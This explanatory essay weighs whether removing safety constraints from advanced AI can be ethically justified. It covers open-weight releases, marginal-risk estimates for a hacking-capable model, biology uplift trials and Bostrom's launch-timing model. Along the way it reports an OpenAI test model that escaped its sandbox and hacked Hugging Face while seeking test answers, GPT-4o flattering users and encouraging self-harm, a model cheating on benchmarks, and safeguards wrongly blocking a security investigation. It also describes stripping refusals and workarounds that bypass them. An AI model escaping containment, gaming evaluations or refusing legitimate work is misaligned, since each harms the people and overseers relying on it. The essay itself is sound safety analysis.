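# Whether deliberately removing safety constraints from advanced AI can be ethically justified

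## What removing safety constraints from an AI system means

Safeguards, or safety constraints, are measures that keep an artificial intelligence system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. The dispute over removing them is mostly about general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These programs are trained on enormous amounts of text, from which they learn dangerous information as well as useful information. They can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by themselves. Removing a safeguard here means knowingly releasing or running a system without a safeguard that it had or could have had.

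Some of the reasons for removing safety constraints are respectable. Safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic first released its model Claude Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology questions, because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release. Specialists interviewed in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) say that unrestricted models can help people who study cyberattacks and police who want to simulate a terrorist plot. A programmer in the same story objects that a very small set of companies now decides what is acceptable. But most of the people an unrestrained system might hurt are not the people who wanted its constraints removed.

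### The layers of safeguard

A developer can build safeguards into the model itself by filtering dangerous material out of the training text, so that the model never learns it, and by training the model to refuse certain requests. The developer can also run separate programs that read what users type and what the model answers, and block either. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how, when that model came out, such a program screened every prompt first, and either sent flagged prompts to a weaker model or refused them. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the answers for 30 days. Such records let a developer monitor for patterns of abuse that can't be seen in any single message, and close the accounts of the people responsible. Finally, the developer can limit who gets access to the model. OpenAI layers its defences against hacking in a similar way, with trained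 refusals, then filters, then detection and disruption of abusers after the fact.

None of these layers is fully secure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that developers have made their models harder to trick but that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Removing safety constraints therefore weakens protection that was already incomplete, and how much it does so depends on which layers are removed.

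Almost everything in that stack assumes a closed model, one that people can reach only through its developer's service. An open-weight model, by contrast, is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) puts Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Zhipu's GLM in this group. Claude and GPT are closed. Strictly, an open-source model also makes its training data and code available. The difference between open-weight and closed models matters more because open-weight models are capable. Epoch AI, a research group, put them about four months behind the closed frontier in June 2026, according to *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

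Few safeguards still work once anyone can download a model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* sorts safeguards into those in the model, those in the surrounding system, those that govern access, and maintenance such as fixing weaknesses quickly. Once weights are public, the institute considers all but the first "largely infeasible". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take the same view in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They say that only the safety training still applies after release, and that people can undo it. Their view carries some weight because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes the GLM models and has a commercial reason to favour open release.

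A developer that releases a model's weights can include filters, which still prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated abusers, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. The developer also can't ban abusers who run the model themselves, since they don't need an account, and it can't recall the model if it finds a fault. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, after which OpenAI restored the earlier version. Had OpenAI found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that year and which has more than three million downloads a month, it could have published a better version and hoped that people switched.

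Filtering the training text withstands tampering best. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute, summarises joint research by the Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering proved more than ten times as effective against deliberate tampering as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues judge that filtering works for whole fields of science but poorly for simpler tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on nearly the same knowledge.

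### Five acts that share the name

Some developers never add safeguards. This is common outside the big chatbot companies. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. Many such tools may not need them, but 23% of the highest-performing ones had high potential for misuse, and well over half of those were fully open source.

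Publishing a model's weights is a less obvious case of removing safety constraints, because the trained refusals are still in place at publication. But the developer knowingly gives up filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw the model, all of which it could have kept, even if nobody ever touches the refusals. A developer might say that it has removed nothing and that others are responsible for any later stripping, but this is at best half right. Developers can publish weights with more or less care. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through its own service, and published the full weights only when its safety evaluations were complete, though that last step was as irreversible as it would have been on the first day.

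Other people then remove the refusals and share the altered models. WYSU reports that by May 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one method of doing this, up from about 600 in 2024. Most users could not make the alteration themselves, but as Tse and colleagues point out, one skilled team can do the work once and ordinary users can download the result.

Vetted access, which means lifting safeguards for chosen users, is much more contained. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same model, except that Fable, the public version, does not respond to requests about security, biology or chemistry.

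Developers also remove safeguards to test their models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions to find out how dangerous the worst version might be. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that the company found no "substantially" greater danger than existing models posed. Tests can also affect systems outside the test environment. In the summer of 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems on its own. Hugging Face's chief executive calls the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026).

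| Act | Who bears the risk | Can anyone undo it? | Can anyone watch how people use the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adding safeguards | Anyone the tool's users can affect | Yes, if the developer hosts the tool; not once people have downloaded it | Only if the developer hosts it |
| Publishing weights | The general public | No | No |
| Stripping safeguards and passing the result on | The general public, with unskilled users now among the possible attackers | No; a hosting site can delete only its own copy | No |
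| Lifting safeguards for chosen users | Those users and whoever they can affect | Yes; the developer can withdraw access | Yes, the developer can |
| Switching safeguards off for a test | The testers, and outsiders if containment fails | Yes; the testers can end the test | Yes, the testers can |

A developer can close an approved user's account but cannot take back what that user learned, so reversing the removal does not reverse the harm. Who can monitor a model also depends on how it is released. Nobody sees what people do with an open-weight model, but thousands of outsiders can examine the model itself for faults. The developer of a closed model can see how it is used, but outsiders can see little of its use or its workings. The main complaint in an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) is that closed models can be breached or misused, or can fail, without outsiders noticing.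 Misuse of a closed model has already occurred. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) opens with the discovery that Claude, which is closed, had been used in ways that could support biological weapons.

These acts differ so much that a defence of one rarely justifies another. For example, a laboratory could be justified in disabling a model's refusals for an afternoon in a secure room but not in publishing the model's weights.

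### Misuse and misalignment

Safeguards are meant to prevent harm from misuse, where a person uses a working system for a bad purpose, and from misalignment, where the system itself acts against human interests, whatever its user wanted. The break-in at Hugging Face counts as misalignment because nobody had told the model to attack the company.

A safeguard against misuse may do nothing about misalignment, and vice versa. Refusals and account bans are aimed at bad users, so they don't catch a system that misbehaves while working for an honest one. The UK AI Security Institute says that safeguards against misuse "are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". To guard against misalignment, developers confine a system to a sealed environment (a sandbox), run monitors that read the reasoning it writes out before acting, or require a person to approve each important step.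 OpenAI's safeguards for its model Astra can pause or end a task when they detect possible misalignment, though Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) notes that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But a sandbox does not protect against a criminal who owns the computer it runs on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists the misuse of open-weight models and the loss of control over AI as separate problems.

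Arguments against removing safety constraints rest on different dangers, depending on the kind of removal. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than closed release does. That seems a fair reading of the evidence so far, but a downloaded model runs under whatever confinement its new owner sets up, and Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone who builds on a published model inherits its flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring. For now, the case against publishing weights rests mainly on misuse, while the case against running a powerful agent without a sandbox or a monitor rests mainly on misalignment and applies equally to closed models.

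Some harms involve neither a malicious user nor a model pursuing its own aims, as when GPT-4o encouraged self-harm. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher who has watched models work without their safety constraints, told WYSU that he worries less about the information they give out than about their cheerfulness, which might encourage an isolated person who mentions building a bomb. Developers trained models to refuse some requests in order to stop criminals, but those refusals also protect that person from the model's encouragement.

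### The question, and the theories that bear on it

The question is whether someone who could run an advanced AI system with or without a safeguard may knowingly leave the safeguard out. This assumes the system already exists or soon will. Whether anyone should build advanced AI is a separate question.

"Knowingly" excludes theft. Stolen weights would be at least as dangerous as published ones, but the developer would not have chosen to release them, though it might be faulted separately for negligent security. "Could" is more demanding than it looks, because a developer with no working filter can still limit access, which is itself a safeguard. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic considered no existing safeguard sufficient for its new Mythos model. It let only a handful of organisations use the model and released a safeguarded public version less than three months later, according to Axios'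 *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A benefit counts in favor of removing a safeguard only if the safeguard prevents it. If a model would have helped to find a new drug with its safeguards on, the drug is not a reason to remove them. Removing refusals can therefore be credited only with the benefits of answers the model would have refused to give. Publishing weights has more benefits that count, because people who can download a model can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a neglected language or study its inner workings. A closed service offers these things only in part or not at all.

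Moral philosophers approach a choice like this in several ways, and a simple example helps to distinguish them. Suppose an ambulance service is considering disconnecting the speed limiters on its vehicles. Crews would reach patients sooner, but they would also be more likely to hit someone on the way.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong according to their outcomes, so a consequentialist wants to know how many people would live and die under each policy. Nobody can know that in advance, so the usual substitute is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If, over a year, there is a 90% chance that the extra speed saves four patients (and otherwise it saves none), and a 10% chance that it causes a crash that kills ten bystanders, the expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6 lives saved. A consequentialist who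 trusts these numbers will disconnect the limiters, unless some other plan, such as a second ambulance station, does better. If the numbers turn out to be wrong, the service can reconnect the limiters after the first bad month. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot reverse its decision in this way, so its estimates need to be more accurate.

Deontology is the view that some duties and rights bind even when breaking them would bring better outcomes. A deontologist may object that the people crossing the road never agreed to bear extra risk for the patients' sake, and the figure of 2.6 is not a reply to that objection. But the objection is not decisive, because an ambulance with its limiter on also endangers pedestrians, and hardly anyone thinks that ambulances violate their rights. A deontologist therefore needs to explain which risks people may impose on one another.

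Virtue ethicists judge an act first by the character it expresses. One manager might disconnect limiters after months of studying the crash records and a public meeting in the town, while another might disconnect the same limiters because the response times looked bad in the annual report. To a virtue ethicist, these are different acts, even if nobody gets hurt in either town.

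## Estimating the harm and the benefit a removal adds

Applying any of these theories requires an estimate of what a removal would change. A consequentialist needs to know how much harm to expect, and a deontologist how much risk strangers would bear. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a removal adds to what would have happened without it. The ambulance service could estimate it from crash records by comparing months with the limiters on and off. A developer can't both release a model and hold it back, so it has to guess what would happen in one of the two cases, and much of the disagreement about particular releases is about that guess.

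### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computers. The estimate starts from a baseline, which is what attackers would do without this model, using other models, older tools and their own skill. If the developer expects attackers to break into 20 hospitals a month without the model and 26 with it, the model adds an estimated six break-ins a month. The other 20 don't count against it, even if attackers use it for some of them.

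How long the release adds six break-ins a month depends on other developers. If a rival is going to publish an equally capable model in five months, there will be 26 break-ins a month from then on, whatever this developer does. The release therefore adds 6 × 5 = 30 break-ins. Someone who treated the increase as permanent would count 6 × 60 = 360 over five years.

Defenders' gains need the same treatment. Suppose hospitals use the model to find holes in their own systems, and this prevents two break-ins a month. They too would have had the rival's model in five months, so the release gets credit for only 10 prevented break-ins, and the net harm is 20. As a formula:

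marginal harm = (harm added per month − harm prevented per month) × months until an equivalent appears

| If the developer held its model back, an equivalent open model would | Net break-ins the release adds over five years |
|---|---|
| already be available | 0 |
| appear after five months | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| appear after a year | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| not appear for five years | 4 × 60 = 240 |

The monthly figures are the same in every row. Two people who agree on how dangerous the model is can still differ twelvefold on the harm of releasing it if one expects a rival in five months and the other in five years.

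The net figure also doesn't show who gets hurt. Most of the prevented break-ins will be at hospitals with a good security team, while most of the extra ones will probably be at hospitals without one. A consequentialist may be content to subtract one number from the other, but patients at the less protected hospitals have less reason to accept that.

### How long a release brings the danger forward

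Five months is a realistic lag for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best open-weight models with earlier closed ones. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

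AISI estimates from these results that the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The network test is the weaker evidence because AISI has few such networks and none has active defenders. The estimate applies only to hacking, and the true gap may be slightly smaller because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, when defenders who can use the best closed models can act before attackers get similar models without safeguards. The formula leaves out this benefit of delay, which depends on defenders using the time. If the hospitals spent the five months replacing old machines, and this prevented one break-in a month over the following year, an early release would cause 12 more break-ins than the table shows.

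AISI's figure measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, so it suits a laboratory that is considering publishing a model at the closed frontier. Z.ai is already the leader among open-weight developers, or is close to it, so it would need to estimate how long the next open-weight developer would take to match it, which AISI did not measure.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used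 the weights once they were public.

Z.ai justified publishing the weights by arguing that defenders need the same tools as attackers. It said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, but it could have done this without publishing the weights.

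Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further, partly on tasks that rewarded finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the company's own results on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in building exploits, or programs that use a flaw to attack a machine. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. Z.ai had wanted a model that was better at finding flaws, and had not aimed to more than double its score for exploiting them.

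Attackers already had GLM-5.2, so releasing the newer model added only the difference between the two. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had tested GLM-5.2 in July. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with hacking skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, but it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. For that kind of work, removing GLM-5.2's refusals would have added little risk, since most of the added risk came from publishing the model.

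On 29 September, about a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Anthropic published an analysis of the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) judged that it significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, though defenders can benefit too. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had withheld from general release, managed 56. On another test, of 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

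Anthropic tested willingness separately from skill. GLM-5.3 refuses when asked outright to attack a critical system, but simple workarounds succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, with 50 trials of each. The 100% came from a copy whose refusals the researchers had removed, which did not make it any worse at answering science questions. The workarounds that users could try against Claude failed. The copy without refusals attempted the attack in every trial, but on the browser test it succeeded about one time in eight.

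Anthropic sells closed models, and a cheap open-weight competitor is bad for its business. Lawfare repeats an anonymous source's claim that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby every few months for a ban on open-weight models. Vonk also notes that Anthropic, in its account, describes the model's safeguards as not "meaningful" without mentioning the two weeks Z.ai spent on safety work. Both companies could be right, since whatever Z.ai added in those two weeks turned out to be removable.

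CAISI, which has no models to sell, gave a milder assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking, but put it about four months behind the best American models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best American model. These results differ from Anthropic's largely because CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits. CAISI also tested the American models without the safeguards that the public versions have.

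The security company Irregular also tested the published model on 13 multistage attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that it refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's strongest result for any open-weight model. Irregular also asked it to find flaws planted in open-source code, but the original code was often in the model's training data. Memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private software.

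### Ways the estimate goes wrong

The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 depends on how it compares with what attackers could otherwise get in August 2026, which included GLM-5.2, other open-weight models, and any closed models whose safeguards they could bypass. Comparing it with Mythos Preview doesn't measure that risk, because hardly any attacker could use Mythos Preview.

The opposite mistake is to call two models equivalent because their overall scores match, when they also need to match in the skill that causes the harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 tied Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on a broad index of useful work, so by that measure Z.ai was adding nothing new. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on Z.ai's run of ExploitBench. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own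 choosing, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

A cheaper model can also lead to more attacks, even if it is no more skilful, because it makes less valuable targets worth attacking. AISI found that tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 could both solve every time cost $15.17 each with Claude and $6.12 with GLM at advertised prices.

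A forecast based on exploits alone may be too low, because exploits are only one part of an attack. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds criminal hackers back, and that a private assistant that helps with many tasks would change their business. If so, GLM-5.2 had already added much of the danger in June, and GLM-5.3 adds less than its higher exploit score suggests.

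Estimates also go wrong when analysts assume that defenders fix flaws promptly. Companies usually patch their office computers, but a specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects the worst damage in old security cameras, door-entry panels and heating systems, which owners seldom update and may not know they have. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, also expects attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase.

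In the hospital example, slow patching extends the harm beyond five months. By then, attackers have found flaws in the hospitals' older machines that they would otherwise only be starting to look for. If that head start leads to two extra break-ins a month for another year, it adds 24, and the net harm rises from 20 to 44. Slow patching also shrinks the benefit, because defenders don't prevent break-ins by finding flaws they can't fix.

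### Misuse so far

The baseline for hacking with AI is well above zero, and much of the evidence comes from closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, hackers whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude to help target more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

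Closed models therefore also cause some of the harm from AI-assisted attacks, so it can't all be attributed to open-weight models. But Anthropic could detect these attackers, cut them off and warn others. If they had used a published model, they could have carried on. The harm that publication adds includes whatever the developer would otherwise have stopped, which may be modest if detection is slow. The ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks using one stolen AI access key. Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed, and it chose these cases because they were notable.

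WYSU counted more than 6,000 altered models on Hugging Face, and according to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. A count of listings shows that the supply is large and growing, but not how many people use these models or for what. A small altered model that writes explicit fiction counts the same as a large one that can write exploits. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware, which excludes casual users but not a criminal group that can rent it.

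However, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, according to Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It is some evidence for his view, because a sudden wave of ruinous attacks would have been hard to miss.

However, it is weak evidence about anything smaller. A month is short, victims often discover a break-in late, and nobody keeps usage records for a model that runs on an attacker's own machine. Investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. Axios reports that researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government in August, but it doesn't identify the model behind them. Lambert's observation makes it less likely that GLM-5.3's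 marginal harm is very high, but does little to show whether that harm is low or moderate.

### What safeguards cost defenders

The strongest evidence that safeguards do harm comes from the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test of their hacking skills and were looking for the test's answers. OpenAI dates the compromise to 11 to 13 July 2026. It didn't notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, and it told Hugging Face the next day. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing who or what had attacked it.

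The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, including live attack commands and stolen credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team first gave this material to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

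Any lesson drawn from this needs some caution, because Hugging Face's business is hosting open models and it did not report how much extra damage, if any, the blocked requests caused. The team lost some time, but it found another tool and finished quickly. Hugging Face's account is specific, though, and its conclusion is narrower than it could have been. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and adds that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

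The case supports publishing weights much better than it supports removing refusals, since the model that helped was the one Z.ai had published, and Hugging Face doesn't mention altering it. It also does little to justify publishing GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.2 had already handled the investigation. To be consistent, an estimate must apply the same test to benefits as to harms, and credit GLM-5.3 only with investigations that GLM-5.2 could not have handled. A missing safeguard also helped to cause the incident. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) points out that OpenAI had deliberately loosened, for its test, the same kind of restriction that later hindered the investigators.

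How often safeguards block legitimate work depends heavily on who is doing the work. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a filter against dangerous requests raised refusals in ordinary use of Claude by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million conversations a day, that would be 3,800 extra refusals daily, most of them presumably mistaken, since few people ask for dangerous things. This is a small burden for the average user, but the refusals won't be spread evenly. Someone who wants help with a cover letter will almost never be refused, whereas Hugging Face's investigators were refused when they most needed help. Estimating what a removal would gain would require the rate of wrong refusals among security researchers or biologists, which an average over all traffic can't provide.

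### Whether AI helps novices in biology

Hacking leaves traces that investigators can count. In biology, the feared harm is a rare catastrophe, so counting past attacks helps little. Researchers instead test whether AI makes inexperienced people more capable.

A simple approach is to test what a model will answer. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more often and in more detail than American models with their public safeguards on, though less often than other Chinese models. But the test scored only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct or whether a beginner could have acted on them.

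A controlled trial gets closer to this by randomly assigning novices to work with AI or with only the internet and comparing the results. Hong and colleagues ran one in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 novices attempted a series of tasks that together resemble the work of constructing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a hindrance, to 2.62.

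The effect is much larger on written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues gave novices such problems relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets of problems for which the researchers had experts' scores.

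These results are compatible. A novice can get a good written plan from a model and still ruin the experiment, because much laboratory work depends on manual skill. The laboratory trial is better evidence about whether a beginner could carry out an attack, while Zhang and colleagues' study is better evidence about how much of the necessary knowledge AI now supplies. Neither can rule out a small effect on a very rare event. If AI raised the share of people able to cause a pandemic from one in ten million to two in ten million, the expected harm would double, but a trial with 153 participants would not detect the change. The models in the laboratory trial are also more than a year old, and newer ones may help beginners more.

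Both trials compared AI with the internet, but estimating the marginal risk of removing a safeguard requires comparing a model that has it with the same model without it. Zhang and colleagues come closest to this, though unintentionally. Almost 90% of their participants with AI said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Removing those safeguards would probably have added little risk, because they stopped so little. That may not be true of the broader filters that developers have since put on their strongest models, because removing a safeguard adds more risk the better it works.

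## Weighing expected gains against expected losses

Once a developer has estimated the effects of removing a constraint, a consequentialist asks whether the gains are worth the losses. For a model like GLM-5.3, that means comparing the break-ins that removal would prevent with the extra ones it would cause. For the far more powerful systems that some developers hope to build, the possible loss is the death of everyone alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people alive today may have reason to accept even quite a high risk of extinction in order to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

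His argument is about when to launch such a system and doesn't recommend removing safeguards. But someone who wants to justify a very dangerous removal by its benefits will probably need a similar argument, because few other benefits are large enough.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom compares AI development to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do. A patient with advanced heart disease might die during the operation, but without it the disease will soon kill him anyway. Everyone now alive is in a similar position, since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Superintelligence might kill us all, but it might also cure disease and ageing.

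In the simplest version of the argument, the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, Bostrom assumes, medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year and gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

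If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400 for those who survived its arrival, developing it would increase expected lifespan as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97%. Even at 90% risk, the average person could expect 140 more years instead of 40. The limit depends heavily on how much longer survivors would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the highest worthwhile risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

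However, an average can obscure how much the possible outcomes differ. Near the limit, the choice is between 40 more years for the typical person and a gamble in which everybody almost certainly dies now. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although its expected value equals that of declining. He addresses both this and the unrealistic choice between now and never in later versions of the model.

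### How long to wait

Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model has 1/40 of the population dying each year, while safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. If that share is 10%, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after a year and 16.2% after two. Each year of work removes less risk than the one before, so eventually further waiting costs more life than it saves. Bostrom's formula puts that point at

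risk at launch = (death rate before − death rate after) ÷ (death rate before + rate of safety progress)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, a continuous rate of 0.105, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to (0.025 − 0.0007) ÷ (0.025 + 0.105), or about 19%. Starting from a risk of 20%, the best wait is then eight months. If safety work halves the risk every year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 3%, which takes 2.6 years.

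Bostrom then applies a discount rate of 3%, so each year of life counts for about 3% less than the year before it, and distant centuries count for almost nothing. Discounting alone cuts the highest tolerable risk in the choice between now and never from 97% to about 44%. He also considers that life after superintelligence might be twice as good, and that an extra year might matter less to someone who already has hundreds. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

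| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years matter less and less | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

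Bostrom calls most of these delays modest, but the risks that remain at launch are large. On the assumptions in the last row, a society that started with a 50% risk would wait more than eight years and then launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

Safety work probably won't progress at a steady rate, though. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study that system directly. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, and then much more slowly. A 16-month pause, the best length in that scenario, would cut a risk of 20% to about 10%. Bostrom's policy, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach the capability quickly and then pause before deploying it widely.

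Another version of the model adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developer launches early after good results and keeps working after bad ones. Under one set of assumptions, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Under another, it shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, people do better overall than with any pause of fixed length. But Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

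Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could move the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that current leads are only a few months.

### What a year's delay must achieve

The same reasoning can show when a safeguard is worth waiting for. Suppose it would take a year to build, and a launch with it would carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. On Bostrom's assumptions, 2.5% of people die during that year and lose the 90% chance of a long life that everyone else still has. This lowers the average person's chance of a long life by 2.5% × 0.9, or 2.25 percentage points. But people who wait also live through the year, which is worth about 1/1,400 of a long life, or 0.07 points. The delay is therefore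 worthwhile if it cuts the risk by at least about 2.2 points, from 12.2% or more to 10%.

That threshold is too high for a delay of one year. Bostrom's rate of 1/40 a year would mean 200 million deaths in a population of eight billion, but 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. His rate gives the right average remaining lifespan but spreads the deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now, when they are old. At the actual rate, the loss from the year's deaths is 0.78% × 0.9, or 0.70 points, and the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by just over 0.6 points.

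The lower death rate also justifies waiting longer to launch. In the model with 10% safety progress a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%, rather than about 19%. The 6% figure is somewhat too low for a long wait, because the people alive today will age and more of them will die each year. Still, the drop shows that much of the case for launching early in the simple model comes from its death rate.

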